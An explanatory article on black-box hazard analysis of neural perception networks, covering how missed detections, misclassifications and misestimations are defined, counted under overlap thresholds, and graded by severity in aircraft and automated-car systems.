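# Black-box safety analysis of perception networks: missed detection, misclassification and misestimation

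## What a hazard analysis does, and why neural networks are analysed from the outside

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of the objects around a vehicle. Nobody can read its internal numbers as reasons for its outputs. Engineers call this property opacity, and it makes it harder to argue that the vehicle is safe. One common response is black-box safety analysis, which does not examine the network's internals. The engineer takes the network's specified task, inputs and outputs, lists the ways an output can be wrong, and traces the effect of each error on the aircraft, train or car.

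A small research system that warns pilots about No Entry signs at airports illustrates the method. These red signs mark areas that aircraft must keep out of, and a distracted pilot who taxis past one may end up on a road or on a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction. Pai (2025) analyses the system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, adapting a design that Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) had assessed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network searches each image for the sign. Conventional software then applies a confirmation rule, which accepts a detection only after enough images in a sequence agree, and a controller passes the confirmed detection to the cockpit as a warning. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the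 warning.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a similar network, a classifier for runway signs in general, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. It takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and processes each image independently of earlier ones. For each sign it detects, it returns a bounding box (the position and size in pixels of a rectangle around the sign) and a class, either "mandatory" or "information". Detectors of this type also attach a confidence score to each box, and the developers choose the score below which the software discards the box. Networks for other tasks also return a distance or a speed, which they can only estimate when they rely on a single camera. Seen from outside, the runway-sign classifier can fail in only a few ways: it can miss a real sign, return a box where there is no sign, assign the wrong class, or get the size or position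 of a box wrong.

### Errors that repeat

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers used in the multiplications and additions that turn pixels into boxes. In both sign systems, the developers train the network beforehand and then freeze the weights. Some networks keep learning in operation, but *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) excludes them because they add further complexity.

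A frozen network is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output. Its errors are therefore systematic, as Pai stresses, unlike the failure of a relay that wears out at an unpredictable moment. If the network misses a No Entry sign in one image, it will miss the sign in that image every time, on every aircraft that carries the same network.

On the taxiway the misses will look random all the same, because the camera hardly ever delivers quite the same image twice. Light, distance, angle and weather change, and some combinations fall where the network is wrong. Pai turns this into a definition of failure probability:

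P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x)

Here x runs over every image the camera could deliver, Pr(x) is the relative frequency of that image in service, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Chance enters only through Pr(x). Suppose the network misses a sign whenever, and only when, a low sun is behind it, and that this happens in 2 per cent of the images that contain a sign. Its miss probability is then 2 per cent. If the aircraft moved to an airport whose taxiways face the evening sun, that probability would rise, although the network's weights would be unchanged. A failure probability for a network therefore means little unless it comes with the operating domain (the places, weather, light and distances in which the network has to work) and how often each condition occurs there. A second copy of the network is also useless as a spare if it receives the same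 images, because it will miss the same signs.

### From harm to a number

A hazard analysis starts with the aircraft and the people in it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. On this definition, safety means a risk below the level society will tolerate.

A hazard, which civil aviation calls a failure condition, is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. The sign-warning system has two that matter: the crew may lose the warning function without knowing it, or the function may malfunction and give a false warning or none. Severity is a grade of a hazard's worst credible effect. Pai keeps the earlier assessment's grade of "minor" for both hazards, the second-lowest of five, because the pilot is still looking out for signs and the system only adds a layer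 of protection. Severity determines the safety target, which is the highest acceptable probability of the hazard. For these two, the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Severity also sets the assurance level, which determines how rigorously a component must be developed. In aviation the levels run from A, for a component whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for one whose failure has no effect on safety. The level depends on how the aircraft uses the component's output, not on what the component contains. Dmitriev and colleagues consider the same sign-classifying network in three roles. If it reads signs aloud to a pilot who remains in charge, level D is enough. If it warns of a "do not enter" sign and brakes when the pilot fails to react, they propose level C. If it feeds the controls of an aircraft that taxis itself, the level rises to B or A.

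Two tools connect the hazard to the component. A fault tree starts from the hazard and breaks it down into the combinations of component failures that would cause it. Under "the warning malfunctions", Pai's tree has branches for the cockpit warning equipment, the controller, random hardware failures and a wrong result from sign detection, and Pai gives each a share of the permitted probability. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the component instead. It is a table in which each row describes one way a component can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. For example, the network misses the sign, so the confirmation rule finds too few detections, no warning sounds, and a distracted crew keeps taxiing.

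The sign-detection branch departs from aviation custom, which gives hardware both a safety target and an assurance level but gives software only the level. Existing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a disciplined process to find mistakes before flight. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues against using hardware-style failure probabilities for machine learning as well. Software failures come from design rather than chance, so on this view a random failure rate is infeasible to measure and would not help anyone find the design flaw.

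This objection is partly right, because a miss probability does not explain why the network misses. But Pai's formula does not assume that the network fails at random. Its miss probability is how often the network encounters images on which it fails, and that frequency exists even if every error is systematic. Estimating it well is a separate problem. Pai uses the probability to set a requirement and does not claim that the same simple model could prove that a network meets it.

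### When nothing has broken

The earlier analysis of the braking system treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai considers this an error. A warning can fail to appear because the network returned no box, even when the braking system and the cockpit equipment are both working.

In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to sort sensor problems. A damaged lens, dead pixels, a camera out of calibration and a bug in the image-processing software are all faults in the strict sense. Fog and rain are not faults, because the camera may be working perfectly in conditions that exceed what it can do.

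A newer car standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers systems that depend on sensing their surroundings and can behave dangerously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. It identifies machine learning as a technology to which this particularly applies. The standard calls the cause a functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the performance falls short. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency, and the component's output is wrong. Whether the vehicle then behaves dangerously depends on the situation.

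Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give an example from their work at the car supplier Bosch. The triggering condition is an unfamiliar road sign that requires drivers to stop. The network's weakness comes from training data without similar signs, and its wrong output is a failure to recognise the sign. The car may then drive on. If the network instead mistakes the sign for another one that also requires a stop, the car still stops and the error does no harm.

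The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and this interpretation is natural for a deterministic network. The reason for keeping the standards separate is practical. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it caused by faults. When a network misses a sign against the sun, no such fault has occurred, because the network has computed exactly what its weights prescribe. Replacing the computer would not help, so the developers have to collect more training data, add a different sensor or narrow the operating domain.

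Pai's fault tree labels the sign-detection branch "insufficient performance" and puts random hardware failure in a separate branch. The distinction makes little difference to the effect on the aircraft, because a cracked lens and a low sun can both cause a missed detection, and the crew get no warning in either case.

### Why reviewers cannot check the weights

If the danger lies in the weights, reviewers might try to inspect them as they do other flight software. DO-178C, the main aviation software standard, requires traceability in both directions between the requirements, the source code that implements them and the tests that exercise that code. For example, a programmer who has written a rule for red signs can point to the lines that contain it.

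A network has no such lines. A training algorithm adjusts the weights automatically, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to trace their values to specific functions. A reviewer who opens the file finds long arrays of numbers, and none of them is the number for No Entry signs. Accuracy and consistency, which reviewers of ordinary software check by reading, are out of reach for the same reason. (The gap matters less at low assurance levels, where the standard requires less of the trail.)

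Software testers normally check their tests with code coverage, which measures how much of the program's structure the tests have executed. If no test has reached a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the program may contain something that nobody asked for. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small program that misbehaves for only one input value. Random tests would almost never hit that value, but a coverage report would show that the branch it triggers had never run.

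For a neural network, the same coverage report is nearly useless. The network's code is simple arithmetic with very few branches, and everything specific to signs is in the data. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100 per cent of the code while activating fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, the network's individual computing units. In one case, a steering network for Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform correctly output a left turn for an image of a bend, but output a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same image. A coverage report would show no missing branch to explain the error, because the difference lies in the numbers that pass through the code.

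Both problems are hard to avoid through mathematical proof, which needs a precise statement of what to prove. The National Academies note that it is unclear how to specify that an image contains a car. Methods exist for proving that a network resists certain small pixel disturbances, but they cover narrow classes of disturbance and, according to the National Academies, do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

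The system-level part of the process still applies to neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the objectives of ARP4754A, the aviation standard for whole systems, are "black-box" goals that do not depend on the technology inside a component. An engineer can identify hazards, grade them, set safety targets and draw fault trees knowing only what the network must do and how its output can be wrong.

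The analysis leaves out the cause inside the network. A missed stop sign is a single row in an FMEA, but Abrecht and colleagues describe different causes that call for different remedies. If someone has put a patch on the sign that makes a brittle network miss it, training on such attacks or adding another type of sensor may help. If the training data contained no signs of that kind, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs may help. An engineer who knows only that the network did not report the sign cannot choose between these remedies, and Abrecht and colleagues conclude that tackling wrong outputs directly will not be enough.

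Correct outputs can also hide a cause of error. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. On photographs of bears in snow and dogs on grass, its answers would have matched those of a system that had learned what a bear looks like.

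## How the failure modes are defined for detection, classification and estimation

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a perception network needs a list of possible wrong outputs. In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that the possible faults depend only on the function, such as finding pedestrians in data from a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). A program of hand-written rules for the same function could fail in the same ways. Unlike with a network, though, its engineers could then read the rules to find out why.

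### Reading the modes off the specification

The Swiss company Daedalean has developed a camera system for detecting other aircraft in flight. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, analyses this system. Conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. For each tile, the network returns a set of boxes, each with a category (fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft, drone and so on) and a confidence between 0 and 1. Tracking software then links the boxes from successive images and works out the other aircraft's relative position, size and time to a possible collision.

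For every real aircraft in view, an engineer can therefore ask whether the system reported it, with which category, and with which numbers. The failure modes follow from these questions. Suppose that an image contains certain objects that the specification requires the network to report. Each has a true class c and true values q, such as its position, size, distance or speed. Each report from the network gives a class ĉ and values q̂. A matching rule pairs objects with reports, so that each object has at most one report and each report at most one object. Then:

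- Missed detection: an object has no matching report.
- False detection: a report has no matching object.
- Misclassification: an object has a matching report, but ĉ ≠ c.
- Misestimation: an object has a matching report, but |q̂ − q| exceeds the permitted tolerance for at least one value.

A missed object cannot also be misclassified, because no report assigns it a class. A report that matches an object can have both the wrong class and the wrong size.

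Whether a result counts as a failure, and which kind, depends on which objects the specification covers. Cima and colleagues show an image in which a helicopter fills a single pixel out of 12 million. If the specification requires detection only at closer range, the lack of a box around it is not a failure. They also mention traffic cones that the network consistently detected as helicopters. An aircraft detector is not required to report cones, so under the definitions above these are false detections. If the network were used in a car and had to recognise cones, the same output would be a misclassification.

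Missed detection and misclassification are also less separate than their definitions suggest, because uncertainty about an object's class can lead to a missed detection. Networks of this kind usually compute a score for each class and one for "no object", and the highest score decides the output. In one example from Cima and colleagues, fixed-wing aircraft and rotorcraft each score 0.45 and "no object" scores 0.1. Something is very probably there, but its class is uncertain. If the next piece of software discards every box whose best class scores below 0.5, it will discard this one and the aircraft will be missed.

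### When a box counts as a match

All four definitions rest on the matching rule, because a reported box hardly ever coincides exactly with the true one. The usual rule relies on an overlap measure called intersection over union (IoU). Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, give it as:

IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

D is the reported box and G is the true box, which a human annotator has drawn in most test sets. The numerator is the area the two boxes share, and the denominator is the total area they cover together. The ratio ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that coincide. A reported box matches an object if this ratio reaches a chosen threshold. Pascal VOC, a public image dataset, uses 0.5, and the driving benchmark KITTI uses 0.7. Testers also adjust the threshold to the class of object.

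A small displacement can greatly reduce the overlap. If a box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A shift of a third of the width reduces it to 0.5, and a shift of about 18 per cent to 0.7. For a distant aircraft six pixels wide, a one-pixel error leaves an overlap of 0.71 and a two-pixel error leaves 0.5. For an aircraft 200 pixels wide, a two-pixel error leaves 0.98.

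The threshold therefore determines how a badly placed box is counted. If the threshold is loose, the box matches the object and the error is a misestimation. If it is strict, the object has no matching box and counts as missed, and the unmatched box counts as a false detection.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A car meets 1,000 pedestrians and cyclists, one at a time. An engineer scores one image from each encounter, taken when the car has to decide whether to brake. The specification accepts a box as accurately placed if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7.

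| What the network returned | Encounters | Matching threshold 0.5 | Matching threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, overlap 0.7 or more | 900 | correct | correct |
| Wrong class, overlap 0.7 or more | 20 | misclassification | misclassification |
| Right class, overlap from 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 50 | misestimation | miss and false detection |
| Wrong class, overlap from 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 5 | misclassification and misestimation | miss and false detection |
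| A box with overlap below 0.5 | 5 | miss and false detection | miss and false detection |
| No box | 20 | miss | miss |

With the threshold at 0.5, the network has 25 missed detections, 5 false detections, 25 misclassifications and 55 misestimations. With the threshold at 0.7, it has 80 missed detections, 60 false detections, 20 misclassifications and no misestimations. The miss rate rises from 2.5 to 8 per cent, although the network and the number of correct outputs are unchanged.

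The two counts would lead a hazard analysis to different conclusions. In an FMEA, a missed detection leads to the car not braking, but in 55 of the 80 misses at the strict threshold, a box was roughly in the right place and the car might well have braked. A false detection leads to needless braking, but a person was present in all 60 of these cases.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) note in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that, under common detection metrics, a box matches an object only if its class is correct. A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist then counts as a miss plus a false detection, so misclassification is no longer a separate failure mode. Under this rule, the invented network has 50 misses even at the 0.5 threshold. A safety engineer who takes a miss rate from a published benchmark needs to know both the overlap threshold and whether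 a match requires the correct class.

The right overlap threshold depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the box. The airport warning system only has to establish that a No Entry sign is ahead, so a loosely placed box is enough. If a system calculates distance from an object's apparent height, its specification also has to include a separate tolerance on distance. A box that is 20 per cent too short but otherwise perfect has an overlap of 0.8 and passes both thresholds, but it makes the calculated distance 25 per cent too large.

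### Errors in time and in confidence

The four modes cover every possible failure for the boxes in a single image. A required object with no matching report is a missed detection. If it has a matching report, an unacceptable class is a misclassification and unacceptable numbers are a misestimation. Every report without an object is a false detection. Two boxes around one cyclist, for example, count as one match and one false detection, and if one box surrounds two pedestrians, at least one of them is missed.

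A vehicle acts on a stream of images, and the network attaches a confidence to each bounding box, so outputs can also arrive late, flicker or have the wrong confidence.

A late output is correct but arrives after the vehicle needed it. The computation may take too long, or the network may recognise the object only when it is already close. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres in a second, so either delay reduces the distance available for braking. When an engineer scores the images one by one, late recognition appears as a run of missed detections followed by correct ones, but slow computation may not appear at all, because the box can be perfect for an image that is already out of date.

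Flickering means that the network reports an object in some images but not in others, or that the object's class keeps changing. In any single image, the failure looks like an ordinary miss or misclassification. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) acknowledge that flickering could be treated as a special case of a missed object, but they list it separately so that analysts will consider it. The rest of the system can make flickering much worse than an isolated miss. For example, the software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time the assigned class changed.

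Confidence is wrong when it does not agree with how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if, for every confidence value p:

P(output correct | confidence = p) = p

In a well-calibrated network, about 70 per cent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. Cima and colleagues cite work from 2005 in which neural networks tended to be well calibrated, and later work in which they no longer were, after training methods had changed and networks had grown. Developers can often correct much of the miscalibration by rescaling the scores after training. Numerical outputs such as box coordinates have no comparable built-in score, but developers can train a network to return a range with each value.

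Calibration is a property of many outputs, not of one. A single wrong box with a confidence of 0.7 does not violate it, because about 30 per cent of such boxes are expected to be wrong. Calibration is also an average, so it can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose that a network always reports 0.7, and is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 45 per cent at night. It is perfectly calibrated over an equal mix of day and night, but badly overconfident at night.

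*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) distinguishes the effects of too much confidence from those of too little. Wrong outputs with high confidence can create hazards, while too little confidence makes the vehicle overcautious, so it completes less of its work. This distinction is useful, but the two cases overlap. If the software discards boxes with low scores, a correct box with too low a score becomes a missed detection, which can also be a hazard.

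The list of failure modes can also grow with the specification. Daedalean's system has to report its own health as well as the traffic around it. If the sun blinded the camera and the system still reported that it was working normally, the status message would be a wrong output. Molloy and McDermid have a category for such problems, called unrecognised sensor failure.

### How published lists divide the errors

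Missed detection, misclassification and misestimation are a convenient short list of what can go wrong with a real object, but published lists divide the errors differently. The closest is Aravantinos and Schlicht's, for an example network that detects pedestrians, bicycles and cars in three dimensions. The typical faults they take from the machine-learning literature are false negatives, false positives, bad classification, and wrong yaw (the direction an object faces), size or position.

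Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, give five examples of errors in perception for highly automated driving: false positive detection, false negative detection, an unreliable confidence estimate, too long a computation time, and a wrong estimate of size or location. They don't list misclassification, although a car has to treat a pedestrian differently from a lamp post. Since the five types are only examples, the omission is not evidence that Sämann and colleagues consider class errors harmless.

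Molloy and McDermid start from methods much older than neural networks. In the simplest classical analysis, analysts ask whether a system might fail to provide a function (omission), provide it when it should not (commission) or provide it wrongly. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for flows through pipes, is more detailed. Analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as No, More, Less and Reverse, to each flow and ask what would happen in each case. Software engineers later cut the set down because simple data values can go wrong in fewer ways than a flow of chemicals.

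A camera image is more complex than a simple data value, so Molloy and McDermid return to the full set of guidewords. They drop the two about the order of events, reinterpret the others for perception, and add "Intermittent". This gives ten guidewords, several of which overlap. For example, "No or Not", "Less" and "Part of" all describe objects that the network has failed to identify. They accept that, with experience, these entries may reduce to simple false negatives and false positives.

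| Mode | Aravantinos and Schlicht | Sämann and colleagues | Molloy and McDermid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | false negative | false negative | No or Not; Less; Part of |
| False detection | false positive | false positive | More; As well as |
| Misclassification | bad classification | none | Other than/Instead |
| Misestimation | wrong yaw, size or position | wrong size or location | Reverse |
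| Wrong timing | none | too long computation time | Early; Late |
| Flickering | none | none | Intermittent |
| Wrong confidence | none | unreliable confidence | none |

An analyst who used only one of these lists would overlook something. Flickering is easiest to forget for analysts who think in single images, and confidence for those used to older engineering methods, whose components did not output confidence scores. The guidewords also cover misestimation poorly. Reverse covers a change of sign, such as reporting an approaching vehicle as moving away, but none of the ten definitions covers a number that is merely too large or too small. Molloy and McDermid do, however, apply More to an overestimated relative speed in a worked example.

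The "early" failure mode has no counterpart in the other two lists. It means that the system identifies an object sooner than it needs to, which may trigger an unnecessary response. Because the output is correct, this would hardly be an error for a perception network alone, and it becomes a problem only through the vehicle's response.

Different lists can assign the same error to different modes. A Tesla once displayed the moon as an amber traffic light, and Molloy and McDermid treat this as a misclassification. Under the definitions given earlier, it is a false detection, because no specification requires a car to report the moon. Either way, the car may slow down for a light that does not exist, and a driver behind it may not expect that.

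For real events, Molloy and McDermid use a different list of five perception failures: unrecognised sensor failure, objects not detected, objects not classified, misclassification and "illusion", which covers both objects that are not there and gross errors about real ones. An object is "not classified" if the system detected it but then rejected it because it could not assign a class. From outside the system, this looks like any other missed detection, but changing the rule for unknown objects may be enough to fix it, whereas an object that the network never picked out needs a better detector.

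### Misperception patterns and the stopped car

Most of these lists describe errors in a single output, but one bad output seldom causes an accident, because tracking software bridges short gaps. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides definitions for sequences. It treats the perception task as a function T that gives the correct output T(x) for every input x. A misperception is an input x together with an output y such that y ≠ T(x). Taken literally, this definition counts every box that is one pixel out of place as a misperception, so it is of little use for assessing safety until the engineer has sorted the errors.

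A misperception pattern selects, from all possible drives, those that contain particular errors in some of their frames (a frame is one input with its output). For example, one pattern covers every frame in which the network misses an object within 20 metres of the car, and another covers every drive in which at least 30 per cent of the frames contain such a miss. Salay and colleagues then pair a pattern with a driving situation in which those errors would lead to a crash, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and call the pair a hazardous misperception pattern.

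The main example is a stopped car on the road ahead. The automated car approaches at 40 km/h, using a lidar-based network that produces ten outputs a second. The automated car should brake gently and stop 4 metres behind the stopped car. If the network misses the stopped car in nine consecutive frames, the tracking software drops it from its record. The automated car then stops braking and, in the worst case, accelerates.

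Salay and colleagues combined a physical model with simulation to find the shortest interruption of braking that makes a crash unavoidable. This interruption lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the obstacle, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. Half a second of acceleration, or five more missed frames, brings the car up to 34 km/h with 15.3 metres left. Even at full braking, it would then need 15.6 metres to stop. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, nine to lose the track and five more without braking.

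The failure pattern is defined as at least 14 misses, which need not be consecutive. This definition is deliberately too broad. It includes a drive with two separate runs of nine misses, 18 in total, even though the tracker compensates for both runs and they are harmless. A safety argument should err in this direction, because the error can only make the network look more dangerous than it is.

The figure of 14 misses applies only to this car. Its full braking is just 2.86 metres per second squared, which is weak for a dry road, and stronger brakes would allow more misses. If the tracker dropped the object after three frames instead of nine, eight misses would be enough to create a hazard. Two vehicles with identical networks can therefore have different hazardous patterns.

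The example also covers only missed detections. Braking would also stop if the network placed the stopped car in the next lane or the system judged that the car was moving. Salay and colleagues mention both possibilities but exclude them by assuming that all information about a detected car is correct.

How misses cluster matters as much as how many there are. If the network misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably keep missing it in every frame. Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction for position errors. Rain may disturb each frame separately, but a reflective surface on the oncoming car will cause errors for as long as that car is in view. Cima and colleagues describe the same contrast in aviation, between isolated errors that changing a single pixel might fix and errors that arise in conditions for which the network had too little training data. In those conditions,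 an error in one image makes an error in the next more likely. A confirmation rule or a tracker handles isolated errors well but persistent errors badly.

### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

Sämann and colleagues use "error" only for the network and "failure" only for the whole vehicle, and they stress that many errors never lead to a failure. The clearest reason is distance. If the network misses a car at 150 metres, it may well detect it at 100 metres, when the vehicle still has plenty of room to brake, whereas a miss at 15 metres may take away the last chance to do so.

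Volk and colleagues calculate whether a missed detection is safety-critical. They predict the movements of all road users over the time the car needs to stop, plus 10 per cent. The miss is safety-critical if the undetected object comes closer than a minimum safe distance in that period. Rain and snow lengthen the stopping time, so a miss that would be harmless on a dry road can be critical on a wet one. Their metric also requires a more accurate bounding box for a near object than for a distant one.

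Volk and colleagues then grade the collision that might follow, by impact speed and by whether the other party is a vehicle with a crumple zone or someone unprotected, such as a pedestrian. They multiply the network's score for that image by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones, and 0 if death is likely. The order of these factors makes sense, but their exact values are a choice, made partly to keep the overall score from falling too quickly. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean a 50% failure rate.

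The direction of an error matters too. In the stopped-car example, the automated car starts to brake when the obstacle is 34.7 metres away, and gentle braking takes 30.7 metres. If the system overestimates the distance by 20 per cent, the car starts to brake at 28.9 metres and has to brake harder than planned. If the system underestimates the distance by 20 per cent, the car starts to brake at 43.4 metres, which leaves more room in front. Early braking is the milder error in this situation, but it can still cause a rear-end collision.

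Standard measures often don't show the direction of an error. A box with half the true area that lies inside the object has an overlap of 0.5, as does a box with twice the true area that encloses it. The small box is the dangerous one for a car deciding whether it can squeeze past. Volk and colleagues therefore add a measure of how much of the true object the reported box covers, which is 0.5 for the small box and 1 for the large one. However, their measure of tracking precision is the average distance between the reported and true positions, which has no sign and so cannot show whether the objects were nearer or farther away than the system reported.

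Misclassifications vary just as much in severity. Mori and colleagues observe that it may not matter if a car confuses a tree with a pole, but it may be critical if it confuses a person with a pole. The direction of the error also matters, since mistaking a child for a dog is probably worse than the reverse. These differences arise partly because software uses the class to predict movement. A planner that receives "pole" instead of "pedestrian" will predict no movement and may not leave room for the person to step into the road. At the airport, a No Entry sign that the network labels as an information sign produces no warning, whereas the opposite error produces a needless one.

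Common metrics for classification and detection ignore these differences, and the classes in public driving datasets do not reflect them well either. Mori and colleagues tried to derive the necessary classes from the German road traffic regulations. They grouped objects by how the law requires a driver to behave towards them, and arrived at 39 categories. Trees and walls can share a category, because a driver has the same duties towards both. They then looked for categories that could serve as a cautious substitute for another, so that a confusion would do no harm, and found only two. They count most confusions between legal categories as critical, because these lead directly to a broken rule.

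That conclusion is probably too strong for a hazard analysis, because a car can break a rule without endangering anyone. It is also based on a single country's regulations, without a driving experiment, and leaves out the different types of traffic sign. The method is still useful because it focuses on what the vehicle must do differently when the class changes. By this test, confusing the two signs in the Bosch example is harmless, because both require a stop.

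An FMEA row labelled "false negative" is therefore too coarse. Aravantinos and Schlicht would have separate rows for a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle, and for a car mistaken for a pedestrian and a pedestrian mistaken for a car. They would also divide errors of direction into bands, such as up to 5 degrees and up to 10 degrees, and could require a different level of rigour for each. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) replaces such bands with a risk function, which calculates how much a given perception error reduces the safety of the complete system. The paper also uses this function in training, so that the network learns to avoid the errors that reduce safety most.

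If the engineer makes the rows finer by dividing them by class alone, they quickly become too many to manage. With 39 classes, there are 1,482 ways to mistake one for another, even before distance or speed is considered. Molloy and McDermid face the same problem with their guidewords, and advise analysts to note when a new entry leads to the same result as an earlier one. Doing this for classes would put all confusions that make the car drive on when it should stop into one row, and all those that make it stop unnecessarily into another.

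## What published hazard analyses found

A hazard analysis applies a list of failure modes to a particular vehicle and ranks their effects. Several teams have done this for systems that contain neural networks, working from a description of the system to identify what could go wrong. Some treat the network only as a source of wrong outputs, while others also look for causes in the training data, the training process or the network's layers.

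### One detector, two rankings

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean analysed Daedalean's traffic detector between July 2020 and May 2021. The detector looks for aircraft that don't carry the compatible equipment that existing collision-avoidance systems rely on. It works in daylight and good visibility. It suppresses its output below 300 feet because traffic on the ground could set off alerts.

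Cima and colleagues consider a system that either shows traffic on a cockpit display, leaving the pilot to decide what to do, or sends the same information directly to a computer that flies the aircraft. For each use, they ask what happens if the system stops working or gives wrong information, whether anything signals the problem, and whether another aircraft is on a collision course at the time. They identify 17 hazards, 11 for the advisory use and six for autonomous flight, and grade each on aviation's five-step scale: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

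The table below gives the main grades. Where Cima and colleagues give a single grade for situations with and without a threat, the table repeats it for both.

| What has gone wrong | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost and announced, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Function lost and announced, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Function lost silently, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
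| Function lost silently, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong information, undetected, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, undetected, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Silent loss with a threat present is hazardous when the system advises a pilot, who may still see the other aircraft in time. The same error from the same network is catastrophic when the aircraft flies itself, because Cima and colleagues assume that neither air traffic control nor another avoidance system will prevent the collision.

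Missing one aircraft is not strictly a total loss of the function, since the detector may be reporting everything else correctly. An analyst could also enter it as wrong information that nobody notices. Pai objected to a similar choice in the earlier analysis of the airport braking system, but here both entries lead to the same grade.

For an aircraft that flies itself, a false detection can be as serious as a missed one. Cima and colleagues grade undetected wrong information as catastrophic because the aircraft might pitch down close to the ground in response. A pilot has a better chance of catching a false detection, because the display can show an enlarged picture of the supposed aircraft and the pilot can ignore the alert if it shows a cloud. The display has no such picture when the network misses an aircraft.

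Cima and colleagues base their grades for the advisory case on the assumption that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. If a crew relied on the display and looked out of the window less, a silent failure would be closer to the autonomous case, and "hazardous" might be too mild a grade. Analysing the network can't test this assumption, so it needs separate evidence, for example from trials with pilots.

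With a threat present, announcing the loss lowers the grade from hazardous to minor for the advisory use, and from catastrophic to hazardous for autonomous flight. A monitor, a separate component that checks the network while the system runs, can announce some losses. For instance, it can measure brightness and contrast and announce that the sun has blinded the camera. But if the network misses an aircraft in an ordinary image, a monitor could detect the error only by finding the aircraft on its own, and Cima and colleagues point out that such a monitor may have to be as complex as the system it checks. They therefore want a high assurance level for the network, the tracking software and the check for unfamiliar inputs together, and they do not accept a separate safety monitor as a reason to lower it.

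Severity depends on use, so an early decision that a component is irrelevant to safety can turn out to be wrong. Car makers label components judged irrelevant "QM" (quality management) and traditionally leave them out of detailed safety analysis. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that AI components with this label can still contribute to hazards.

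The hazard table for the traffic detector stays entirely outside the network. The next steps would be a fault tree and an assurance level for each component. EASA and Daedalean removed both from the public version for confidentiality, so outsiders can see how bad a missed aircraft would be but not how often the network may miss one. (Pai's fault tree for the sign-warning system is public.)

### Outputs that meet the requirement and still cause harm

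An FMEA normally covers causes as well as effects. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), which applies the method to vehicle cameras, describes four stages: identifying the failure modes, confirming the causes and effects of each, ranking them by probability and severity, and acting on the worst. An analyst can often name a physical cause for a camera failure, such as a broken lens, but it is much harder to identify the cause of a network's failure.

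Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted FMEA to classifiers in 2019. According to the 2021 survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, their method identifies failure modes and risk levels in the perception models of automated vehicles. Based on this description, it belongs with the analyses that start from wrong outputs.

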